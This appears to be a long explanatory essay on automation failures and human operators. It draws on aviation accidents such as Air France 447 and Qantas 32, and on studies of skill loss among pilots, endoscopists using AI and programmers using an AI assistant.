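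In an earlier version of the software, other functions suppressed the effect of this mistake. The manufacturer changed those functions in 1998 to make the unit easier to repair, which exposed the mistake again without anyone knowing it was there. Johnson and Holloway (2007) use the incident in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* to discuss the risks of software that conceals failures in this way.

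Engineers had no warning of the failure from testing or experience. They had tested all the unit's navigation software, but never with a high reading from one failed accelerometer, followed by a restart and a second failure. On four occasions, two accelerometers had failed in other units of the same type, but none of those units had reported false data.

A maintenance computer had recorded an internal failure in the unit with the broken accelerometer, and mechanics could read the message whenever the aircraft was on the ground. Boeing told airlines they could leave such a unit in place, and that replacing it at this stage was an economic decision rather than a safety one. The message was also too general to show that the unit was getting worse. A processor failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005, but neither would have produced a new message, because the existing one already covered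 both.

Boeing also trusted the unit's spare parts to prevent unreliable airspeed, so it supplied no checklist for that problem on the 777, although it did for its other aircraft types. If several sources of data failed together, a message was supposed to direct the pilots to the right checklist, but it never appeared. The ATSB concluded that the crew faced a situation previously thought impossible, with no training for it and no checklist for the false airspeed.

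Other automatic systems made the crew's job harder. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, but the autothrottle, which controls engine power, responded to the false low speed by adding thrust. He pressed its disconnect switches but left it armed, so it could start again by itself. When the crew re-engaged the autopilot, the nose pitched up again. The captain eventually flew by hand without further trouble and landed at Perth. The psychologist Gary Klein, also quoted by Macroresilience, describes the crew's difficulty as a general problem, saying that an accident that gets past many defences is hard to diagnose because the operator has to deal with the defences as well.

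But an extra defence also helped this crew. Boeing had built the main flight computer to compare the unit's readings with those of a separate backup and to moderate extreme values. Boeing kept this comparison even though analysis during development suggested that such values could never occur, and the ATSB found that it prevented a more severe upset. Rasmussen's point is therefore a better argument for finding and repairing the faults that barriers hide, even when everything seems to work, than for having fewer barriers.

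The experts who investigated the Iberian blackout similarly found that many generators had protection settings that did not match the rules, and that some disconnected at too low a voltage. On an ordinary day the loss of one generator matters little, so operators have little reason to ask why it happened. The experts recommended that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, to find wrong settings before they contribute to another cascade.

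In July 2005, the failure that would occur on Flight 124 seemed impossible. After the flight, the manufacturer corrected the software and Boeing wrote the missing checklist. By the following spring, the airline had made unreliable airspeed a standard exercise in its simulator training.

### What kinds of failure do operators meet?

None of this shows what proportion of real interventions involve unforeseen failures. To find out, researchers would need to sample occasions when operators stepped in, including the many that ended uneventfully, and check whether the designers had foreseen each failure. Accident reports can't replace such a sample, because investigators mostly study cases that went badly.

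Classifications of automation failure at least show what else operators have to handle. Van Paassen and colleagues divide failures into four classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A part breaks, or its power supply fails | A sensor or motor stops working |
| Design | The automation works as programmed but does not help, often because designers did not foresee the situation | A cockpit door on a Boeing 737 MAX opened automatically when the cabin lost pressure, and blocked a lavatory door |
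| Coordination | People cannot see, understand or control what the automation is doing | Pilots mistake which mode the autopilot is in |
| Systemic | Several automatic functions, the surroundings and the operators interact badly | Near Amsterdam in 2009, one system on a Turkish Airlines 737 cut the engine power while another held the aircraft on its flight path, and it stalled |

Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a similar scheme in 2023, which van Paassen and colleagues summarise. It distinguishes isolated component failures, failures in how automatic functions work together, failures between people and automation, and human and organisational mistakes. Skraaning and Jamieson sort failures by their visible symptoms, whereas van Paassen and colleagues sort them by how they come about.

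Designers are familiar with much of what the two schemes cover, though neither scheme divides failures into foreseen and unforeseen. Engineers expect sensors to break. Confusion over autopilot modes is common and well known, and it can happen even when every part is working as intended. Operators also step in when automation reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for, and designers often plan for this. For example, designers of cars that steer and brake themselves under supervision count on the driver to take over when the automation can't handle a situation.

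Familiar faults can also be deadly. The ATSB cites a 1999 article in Boeing's magazine that counted more than 300 accidents and incidents since October 1988 in which instruments gave crews false information. In February 1996, a Boeing 757 crashed after taking off from the Dominican Republic, killing 189 people, because a blocked tube gave false airspeed readings. That October, another 757 crashed off Peru with blocked air-pressure ports, killing 70. Engineers had known for decades that these openings could become blocked. The article argued that better-prepared crews could probably have prevented such accidents, though Boeing, as an aircraft manufacturer, has an interest in that conclusion. It recommended, among other things, that pilots know enough about their systems to tell true readings from false ones.

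The 757 crews faced a known fault that automation had not removed. Boeing built the 777 to handle bad readings automatically, and the false readings that reached the crew of Flight 124 had a cause nobody had considered. One comparison can't establish a trend, but this one fits the filtering argument's prediction that better automation leaves operators with fewer and stranger failures.

The failures that reach operators are more likely to be mostly unforeseen in systems where automation handles known faults very well and the surroundings are open. Where automation is cruder, operators probably spend more of their time on ordinary faults.

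Designers can also foresee a fault without foreseeing how it will appear to the operator. MCAS was software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft close to a stall. As van Paassen and colleagues explain, its designers expected pilots to handle a malfunction with an existing checklist for a stabiliser that moves by itself. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the false sensor reading that set off MCAS also disturbed the captain's speed and altitude displays, shook the control column and produced several other warnings. The pilots had a procedure for the most important fault, but they had to identify that fault among many other problems.

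## What does an operator do when no procedure fits?

The Boeing 737 MAX pilots had a procedure, but they first had to work out which fault they were facing. Operators with no matching procedure have to identify the fault and also devise a response, reasoning from their mental model of the system.

### Reasoning from a mental model

In an invented example, an operator looks after a water tank with a floor area of 5 square metres. The pumps should keep the water level constant, but the displayed level is falling by 2 centimetres a minute and no plant procedure fits the situation.

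The operator first has to notice that something is wrong, which requires knowing what to expect. A person who didn't know that the inflow should equal the outflow would only see a number changing. Next, the operator has to decide which readings to trust. The flow meters show equal flows in and out, so either the level display is faulty or water is escaping somewhere without a meter.

The operator can test these hypotheses by working out what each one predicts. If the display is right, the tank is losing

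0.02 m × 5 m² = 0.1 m³, or 100 litres, every minute

After ten minutes there should be about a tonne of water on the floor, unless it is running into a drain. A colleague can walk over and look. This is a good test because it is quick and harmless, and the result depends on which hypothesis is true. Draining the tank to inspect the display would be more conclusive, but it would stop the plant.

Meanwhile, the operator has to keep the plant stable. Topping up the tank could flood it if the display is wrong, whereas slowing production does little harm either way. The operator then chooses a goal, such as carrying on at reduced output or shutting down, acts on it and watches the response. If the plant does not respond as predicted, the operator has to reconsider.

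People seldom work through these steps in order. Experienced operators often recognise a problem and skip several, and pilots usually have to stabilise the aircraft before they do anything else.

Deciding which readings to trust is hard because two readings that agree may come from the same faulty source. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), which covers the loss of Air France Flight 447, gives an example from an earlier accident. In October 1996 the pilots of an Aeroperu Boeing 757 with blocked air-pressure ports stopped believing their altimeters and relied on altitudes that a controller read to them from radar. But the controller's figures came from the aircraft itself, which was transmitting the same false altitude. The pilots did not realise this, and the aircraft hit the sea.

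Reasoning is also slow. A pilot may have to replace one understanding of the situation with another, which the BEA says takes a lot of time and attention. The BEA therefore wants pilots to have reflexes for the first actions in an emergency, so they can act as soon as they notice a problem, before they understand it.

### Startle, surprise and stored routines

Landman, Groen and colleagues distinguish startle from surprise in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (2017). Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise occurs when events do not match what a person expected, and even a quiet display can cause it.

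People make sense of events through a frame, an overall explanation that guides where they look and what they expect next. They can often fit an event that differs slightly from their expectations into the frame, but a large difference may force them to replace it, which takes concentration. Stress makes this harder, partly by drawing attention to whatever is most alarming.

In December 1974, the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 kept believing they were flying too fast even as the aircraft approached a stall. They had left the heating for their speed probes off, ice blocked the probes, and the display showed a very high speed. An overspeed warning sounded. Soon afterwards the control column began to shake, which warns of a stall and normally means that an aircraft is flying too slowly. Because the pilots already believed their speed was too high, they took the shaking for a vibration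 that some aircraft produce at very high speed and tried to slow down. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

Reason argues in *Human Error* that such errors occur because people match a situation to ones they have met before and tend to choose the response they have used most often. This usually works because most situations are common, but in an unfamiliar failure the closest match may be misleading. Reason thought that people prefer matching to working things out, even when they have time, and that stress strengthens this preference.

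His theory is plausible but hard to test against accident reports, because once investigators know what a crew did, they can nearly always find a habit it resembles.

### Air France Flight 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, at night and in cloud. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in charge. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and his colleague had 6,547.

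An airliner measures its speed through the air with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes. At 2:10:05 the speed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to take over, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after.

The flight control computers also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", a set of rules with fewer protections. A wing stalls and loses lift when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In normal law the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, but in alternate law they only warn of one. The A330 did not show the pilots the angle of attack directly.

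No airliner in level cruise loses over 200 knots in a few seconds, so the readings had to be wrong. At 2:10:16, eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot who wasn't flying said that they had lost the speeds, and he also noticed the change to alternate law. A pilot who had got this far could have worked out a response without a checklist. The aircraft had been flying level with its nose about 2.5 degrees up and its engines at cruise power, and if nobody changed either, it would carry on at roughly the same speed. A simulation for the BEA supports this, showing that without the pilot's inputs the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed height.

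However, the pilot flying was already moving the stick. A gust had rolled the aircraft to the right, and he corrected with very large sideways movements while pulling the nose up to 11 degrees. The stall warning sounded twice in the first ten seconds, each time for less than a second. Both warnings were genuine, because at cruising speed the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the warning. But a 2004 Airbus bulletin listed false stall warnings as a possible symptom of bad speed data, which gave the crew some reason to distrust them.

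The altimeter was still accurate to within a few hundred feet. The copilot who wasn't flying saw that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. Climbing without extra power costs speed, and a rough calculation shows how much. If thrust only balances drag, then

v₂² = v₁² − 2gh

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds before and after the climb, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height gained. An A330 at this height and speed moves through the air at about 237 metres a second. A climb of 2,500 feet, or 762 metres, would reduce that to about 203, a loss of 14 percent. No pilot does this sum in an emergency, but the principle is basic, and it would have told the crew that they were slowing down even without a speed display.

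At 2:10:36 the left-hand display became correct again and showed 223 knots. The pilot flying had begun to lower the nose, and by 2:10:49 the pitch was down to about 6 degrees. Two seconds later the stall warning started again, and this time it sounded for 54 seconds. He moved the thrust levers to full power and pulled the nose up.

There are several possible reasons for this decision:

- Air France pilots had practised responding to stall warnings at low altitude, where they applied full power and expected to lose little height. They were also supposed to reduce the angle of attack, so he may have fallen back on half of a stored routine.
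- Pulling back is safe in normal law, in which he had done most of his flying on the type.
- The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot how to steer, had disappeared and come back by itself. At different times it was set for a climb of 6,000 or 1,400 feet a minute.
- He may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, a danger that pilot training emphasised.

The flight recorders do not show which of these mattered.

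About fifteen seconds after the warning started, all three speed displays showed 185 knots. For roughly the next half-minute, the crew had combined evidence of a stall: correct speed readings far below cruising speed, a continuous stall warning and probably strong vibration.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. To avoid false alarms, designers had made the warning switch off when all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading.

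The captain could still have inferred the stall from the nose position and the rate of descent. The last recorded values make the reasoning clear. The aircraft was moving forward over the sea at 107 knots and falling at 10,912 feet a minute, which is about 108 knots. Its path therefore sloped down at about 45 degrees, while its nose pointed 16 degrees *up*. Ignoring wind, the angle of attack was about

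45° + 16° = 61°

On special flights Airbus made after the accident, test pilots found the vibration at about 10 degrees severe enough to deter them from going further. But the inference depends on trusting the instruments, and by 2:12:02 the two copilots were saying they had no displays or valid indications.

About fifteen seconds later the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid and the stall warning came back on. If he was testing an idea, the response would have given him reason to think he was wrong. But the pattern wasn't consistent. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and the BEA links two of those restarts to nose-*up* inputs.

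Air France Flight 447 hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a trade-press summary, the pilots never mentioned the stall warning, the vibration or the stall.

### A foreseen failure

Flight 447 is an imperfect example of an epistemic failure, because Airbus already had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. For this stage of flight, it involved switching off the automatic systems, setting the nose to 5 degrees and adjusting the thrust to a recommended value. The weakness of the probes was also known. AVweb notes that modifications to the aircraft began two days before the crash, and that the European regulator had studied earlier icing events and decided not to make the change compulsory.

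All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. But the exercise covered low altitudes, and Air France pilots told investigators that it involved little or no surprise. The failure was therefore unfamiliar to this crew mainly because it appeared suddenly, at high altitude and along with many other messages.

The BEA also studied thirteen other flights on which A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. As far as investigators could tell, none of the crews applied the procedure, and four did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed. Yet every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. The pilots concentrated on the flight path and either kept the nose at its cruise position or descended to gain a safety margin.

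A wider comparison of crew statements suggests why crews didn't use the procedure. Some had trouble choosing a procedure amid so many warnings. Others were certain their speed readings were wrong, and took the procedure's title to mean it was for cases of doubt.

Most of these crews seem to have managed without the written rule or much detailed reasoning, because blocked probes usually clear within a minute or two. But the sample is biased towards good outcomes, since it consists of flights that ended safely. The BEA left out a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM because there was no crew report. When that A330's autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled up, one as far as the stick would go. Unlike the Air France crew, they responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

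### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine exploded on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 carrying 469 people, about four minutes after it left Singapore. The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) traces the explosion to an oil pipe whose wall was too thin in one place. The pipe cracked, and the leaking oil caught fire. The heat separated a turbine disc from its shaft, and the disc spun faster until it burst. Fragments went through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires.

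Regulators had partly foreseen this failure. They knew that discs could burst and required manufacturers to limit the danger, for example by keeping backup wiring away from the main wiring. But this engine did not behave as Rolls-Royce had anticipated in design and testing, and the damage was worse than regulators had modelled. The failure therefore looks at least partly epistemic, although it began with a manufacturing defect that Rolls-Royce had missed several chances to catch.

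When the pilots heard two bangs, the captain immediately pressed the buttons that hold altitude and heading. He expected the automatic system to reduce thrust as the aircraft levelled off, noticed that it hadn't, and pulled the thrust levers back himself. The autopilot still worked, so the aircraft was stable within moments, before anybody knew what had happened.

The central warning display then began to fill with messages, each with its own steps. The first officer followed the steps for an overheating turbine, and the crew shut the engine down. They tried twice to discharge each of its two fire extinguishers but never received confirmation that either had worked.

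The crew discussed returning at once, climbing or staying where they were. Because the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, they decided to circle while they dealt with the messages, and kept reviewing that decision. They asked controllers for a holding area within 30 nautical miles of the airport. Circling nearby gave them time and kept a runway close, though it fixed none of the faults.

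The crew took about 50 minutes to work through the first set of procedures, and they did not follow every one automatically. When messages about the fuel system appeared, they decided not to transfer any more fuel between tanks, because they didn't know whether the system was intact. They also looked for evidence that their displays could not show. The second officer went into the cabin, where a passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out a fuel leak in the tail camera view on the entertainment system. The second officer then went to the lower deck and saw the damaged wing.

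They also had to find out whether the aircraft could stop on the runway. The extra pilots entered nine failed systems and the maximum permitted landing weight into a landing calculator. It gave no result, because the distance it worked out was longer than the runway. When they entered the actual weight, it showed that they could land with 100 metres to spare, even though that weight was about 41 tonnes above the maximum.

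A heavier aircraft needs more runway, so this looks absurd. The ATSB explains that the software multiplied the distance by a safety margin. At or below the maximum landing weight it applied the margin once for every failed system, but above that weight it applied the margin only once. Suppose the margin was 5 percent (an invented figure). One application multiplies the distance by 1.05. Nine applications multiply it by

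1.05⁹ ≈ 1.55

The second answer was realistic, though the crew had little room for error. Before the approach they flew gentle handling checks, and they repeated these each time they changed the aircraft's configuration for landing. These simple tests, done at a safe height, showed them how the aircraft handled, which they could not have learned from any checklist. They lowered the landing gear with the emergency system, landed and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. Nobody on board reported injuries.

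### Comparing the two flights

The Qantas crew did many of the things in the tank example, whereas the Air France crew identified the first problem but never agreed on what was happening afterwards. The two flights differed in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that better reasoning saved Flight 32.

| | Air France 447 | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first failure to impact or landing | 4 minutes 23 seconds | About 1 hour 46 minutes |
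| Pilots in the cockpit at the start | 2 | 5 |
| Their combined flying experience | About 9,500 hours | About 72,400 hours |
| Conditions | Night, in cloud | Morning, good visibility |
| Autopilot | Disconnected at once | Available until shortly before landing |

The Air France crew had only 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the continuous stall warning. The Qantas crew spent longer than that on their first message. They might have reasoned less well too if their autopilot had failed and their speed readings had been false.

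The extra pilots may have mattered less than the table suggests. They made announcements, gathered information and helped with the landing calculation. The ATSB thinks the captain and first officer would probably have responded in much the same way without them, but might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks. This is an expert judgement that can't be tested.

The crew of Flight 32 relied on both rules and reasoning. They spent most of their time on procedures, and the ATSB judged that they had followed standard practice. They used their own reasoning to decide when to stop following the prompts, what else to check and how much time to take.

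Two flights with opposite outcomes can illustrate how people reason, but they can't show how often reasoning succeeds or whether different training would have changed the outcomes. The thirteen other speed failures are a better comparison for Flight 447 because the aircraft and the fault were similar, but they are few and not a random sample. Researchers need to give many crews the same failure in a simulator to separate the effect of surprise from other factors.

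Flight 447 is also weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. One copilot correctly identified the lost speed readings within eleven seconds, while the other was already pulling the nose up. Their first problem was flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, a job the autopilot normally did.

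## Which skills do operators lose when a machine does the work?

The copilot flying Flight 447 may have been out of practice, but the accident isn't enough to show it. A pilot may also handle an aircraft badly because he is startled or was never taught to fly it by hand at high altitude.

People use the word deskilling for several losses. An operator can lose the manual skill needed to steady a process, the ability to diagnose faults and plan a response, or awareness of what the system is currently doing. An operator who started work after the process was automated may never have learned the skill. These losses have different causes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

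### How each loss happens

Manual skill consists largely of knowing when to move a control and how far. Bainbridge describes studies in which operators had to bring a plant to a new level of output. Experienced operators did this smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced operators overshot, corrected and overshot again. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who only monitors will gradually become inexperienced. Someone who can no longer predict how the plant will respond has to wait for the result of each action before choosing the next. This also makes diagnosis harder, because a swinging output could come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy control.

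Diagnosis and planning depend on knowledge of the process, and Bainbridge gives two reasons why automation weakens it. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. An operator who controls a plant by hand does both every day. Trainees who learn the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, will not understand much of it and will struggle to recall it on the job.

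Awareness of the current state isn't a skill, and an operator who has lost it can recover it given enough time. But automation can hide what the operator needs to see. Bainbridge notes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so nobody sees the trend until the system can no longer do so. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) gives the example of China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985 its crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, the pilot became disoriented, and the Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet towards the ocean.

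The fourth loss affects the next generation of operators. When Bainbridge was writing, former manual operators were monitoring many of the new automated plants, and some people worried that the plants were "riding on their skills". Their successors would not have those skills. A finding of little harm in the first generation could therefore be a poor guide to the second.

Sellen and Horvitz treat over-trust as a separate problem from skill loss. An operator who can check the machine but doesn't may look exactly like one who has forgotten how.

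Operators sometimes resist these losses. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value being able to take over. Running the process manually must also have given the operators some practice.

### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested manual and mental skills separately. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots through about five hours of tests, mostly in a simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. Each flew with a copilot who worked for the experimenters and carried out instructions but offered no advice.

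In one condition the 16 pilots flew without the autopilot or the flight director, which only two of them said they ever practised. Even so, while approaching the airport area they left their assigned course on 1 of 48 occasions and strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude on 5. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0 and 1. The differences in this phase of flight were not statistically significant, although a sample of 16 could easily miss a moderate effect. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' manual skills as a little rusty but largely intact.

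The researchers then took away the navigation computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All of them had learned to do this early in their careers, and none had kept it up. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. After that they did much worse. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't land must break off the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Four pilots read a descent from the chart, said it aloud and never started it. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

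The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Casner told the science news service Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

Finally, the researchers introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that would have announced them.

| Fault | Pilots who noticed a problem | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | Consequence |
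|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed displays were false | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning |

The false airspeeds resemble the fault on Flight 447. Fourteen of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the rest had between 4 and 13.

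These results suggest that mental skills decline more than manual ones, but they can't show that automation caused the decline. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, and nobody had measured the same pilots before they got used to automation. Navigating by beacon may always have been harder than holding an altitude. A crew from 1975 might have made some of the same mistakes, though probably fewer, since they would have navigated by beacon every day.

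An older experiment did include an earlier test. Casner and colleagues report that in 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient at flying on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had survived surprisingly well, but their ability to recall procedures, do mental calculations and picture the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly. This is better evidence of loss, but the loss came from complete inactivity, whereas airline pilots who use automation still fly often and are supposed to follow what the computer is doing and check its work.

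Whether pilots follow along while the autopilot flies may matter a great deal. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked 16 pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with about 7 percent when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), though with so few pilots the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Mind-wandering correlated more strongly (0.76) with the number of stall warnings in the airspeed test.

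They suggest that pilots who habitually let their minds wander while the automation flies get less mental practice, so their skills decay. That is plausible, but the researchers measured the wandering in the same sessions as the errors, so a pilot with intact skills may have lost track of the flight because he was thinking about something else. All five pilots who never looked at a second altimeter left their assigned altitude, but it is unclear whether they had forgotten how to cross-check or trusted the altimeter in front of them.

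The instrument faults are the part of the study most relevant to the argument about unforeseen failures. Navigating by beacon mostly means following a chart, which is closer to rule-based than to knowledge-based behaviour. The evidence that automation weakens pilots' reasoning therefore rests mainly on how 16 people handled three faults. It is consistent with Macroresilience's claim that automation keeps operators at the level of novices, but hardly proves it, especially since these pilots noticed nearly every fault and correctly diagnosed most of them.

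### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Doctors who use AI during colonoscopies are easier to study than pilots, because they do the same task many times a week and hospitals record the results. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

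Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was switched on. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

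The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop was still significant after adjusting for age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, at about 0.06. If the doctors did become worse at finding growths, they were probably missing the less dangerous ones.

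The study can't establish that AI caused the drop. Switching the AI on and off by date gives a fair comparison of examinations with and without it, but by then every doctor had been exposed to it. To isolate the effect on the doctors, researchers would have to give the AI to some of them at random, then compare how they and the other doctors perform without it. A before-and-after comparison also reflects anything else that changed that winter. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists trends over time, changes in the patient mix and seasonal variation as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

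A Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
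|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

This is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss like the Polish one. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that interval would mean:

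odds before = 0.283 / 0.717 = 0.395

odds after = 0.395 × 0.76 = 0.300

detection rate after = 0.300 / 1.300 = 23.1 percent

That would be a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The results for the less experienced doctors are even harder to judge. On average, they began the last phase well over a year after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

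The two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian results would have shown no change if the doctors had started to miss only polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and suggest that the effect may be temporary. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for a marker might search less widely on a day without AI, but return to old habits after they stop using it altogether. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, though hospitals would still have reason to worry about it.

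Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI and found that the doctors' detection without AI held steady. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

### Skills that never form

Experienced doctors and pilots can lose skills they already have, while beginners may never develop them if a machine does the work they would have learned from. Experiments are much easier with beginners, because researchers can choose a skill that none of the participants has and randomly assign who uses the machine.

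Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. All of them used Python at least once a week, and most had been programming for seven years or more, but none had used Trio. They had to complete both tasks as fast as they could, within 35 minutes. Half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and explaining the main concepts.

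The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.738 standard deviations. The paper describes the point difference as 17 percent, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percent. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the average participant with AI did worse than about 77 percent of those without it. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, so the study can show causation in a way that the studies of pilots and doctors can't. It also supports Bainbridge's point about feedback, because the largest gap between the groups was on questions about finding errors, and the participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The authors have ties to Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so they had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the harm.

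But the experiment lasted about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library. The researchers also had trouble keeping the control group from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35 percent of that group used it anyway. In the next, about 25 percent still did despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to a different recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens.

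The recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

| How participants used the AI | Number | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
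| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this part of the study is no longer a randomised comparison and can't show that AI does no harm when people ask for explanations. Curious or able programmers may ask more questions and would have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the one with the best score has only two people.

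A study of trainee doctors suggests the opposite. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with and without AI, and reported that those trained with it did better work later. The evidence is weak because the study included only six doctors and did not assign them at random. The result is still plausible, because a trainee must look at each polyp the AI marks and decide what to do, and may learn from the marks what to look for. A beginner programmer has much less to do when an AI assistant writes the whole program.

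Nobody knows how common this kind of loss is outside experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data companies now collect are badly suited to measuring it. Records of more than four million conversations with an AI assistant show that skilled professionals are among its heaviest users, and that people work with the AI in about 57 percent of use and hand the task over in 43 percent. These records show people using skills they already have, but reveal very little about whether beginners are acquiring new ones. The paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

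Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise AI agents lose the abilities they need to do it. These agents are programs that carry out many steps by themselves while a person approves or stops them. They also worry that beginners who rely on agents may never learn enough to supervise them. Shen and Tamkin also expect agents to cause more skill loss than the chat assistant in their study, since their participants at least had to think about what to type. Both predictions are reasonable, but a study in which people used a chat assistant for an hour is weak evidence for them.

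### Does more automation make take-over worse?

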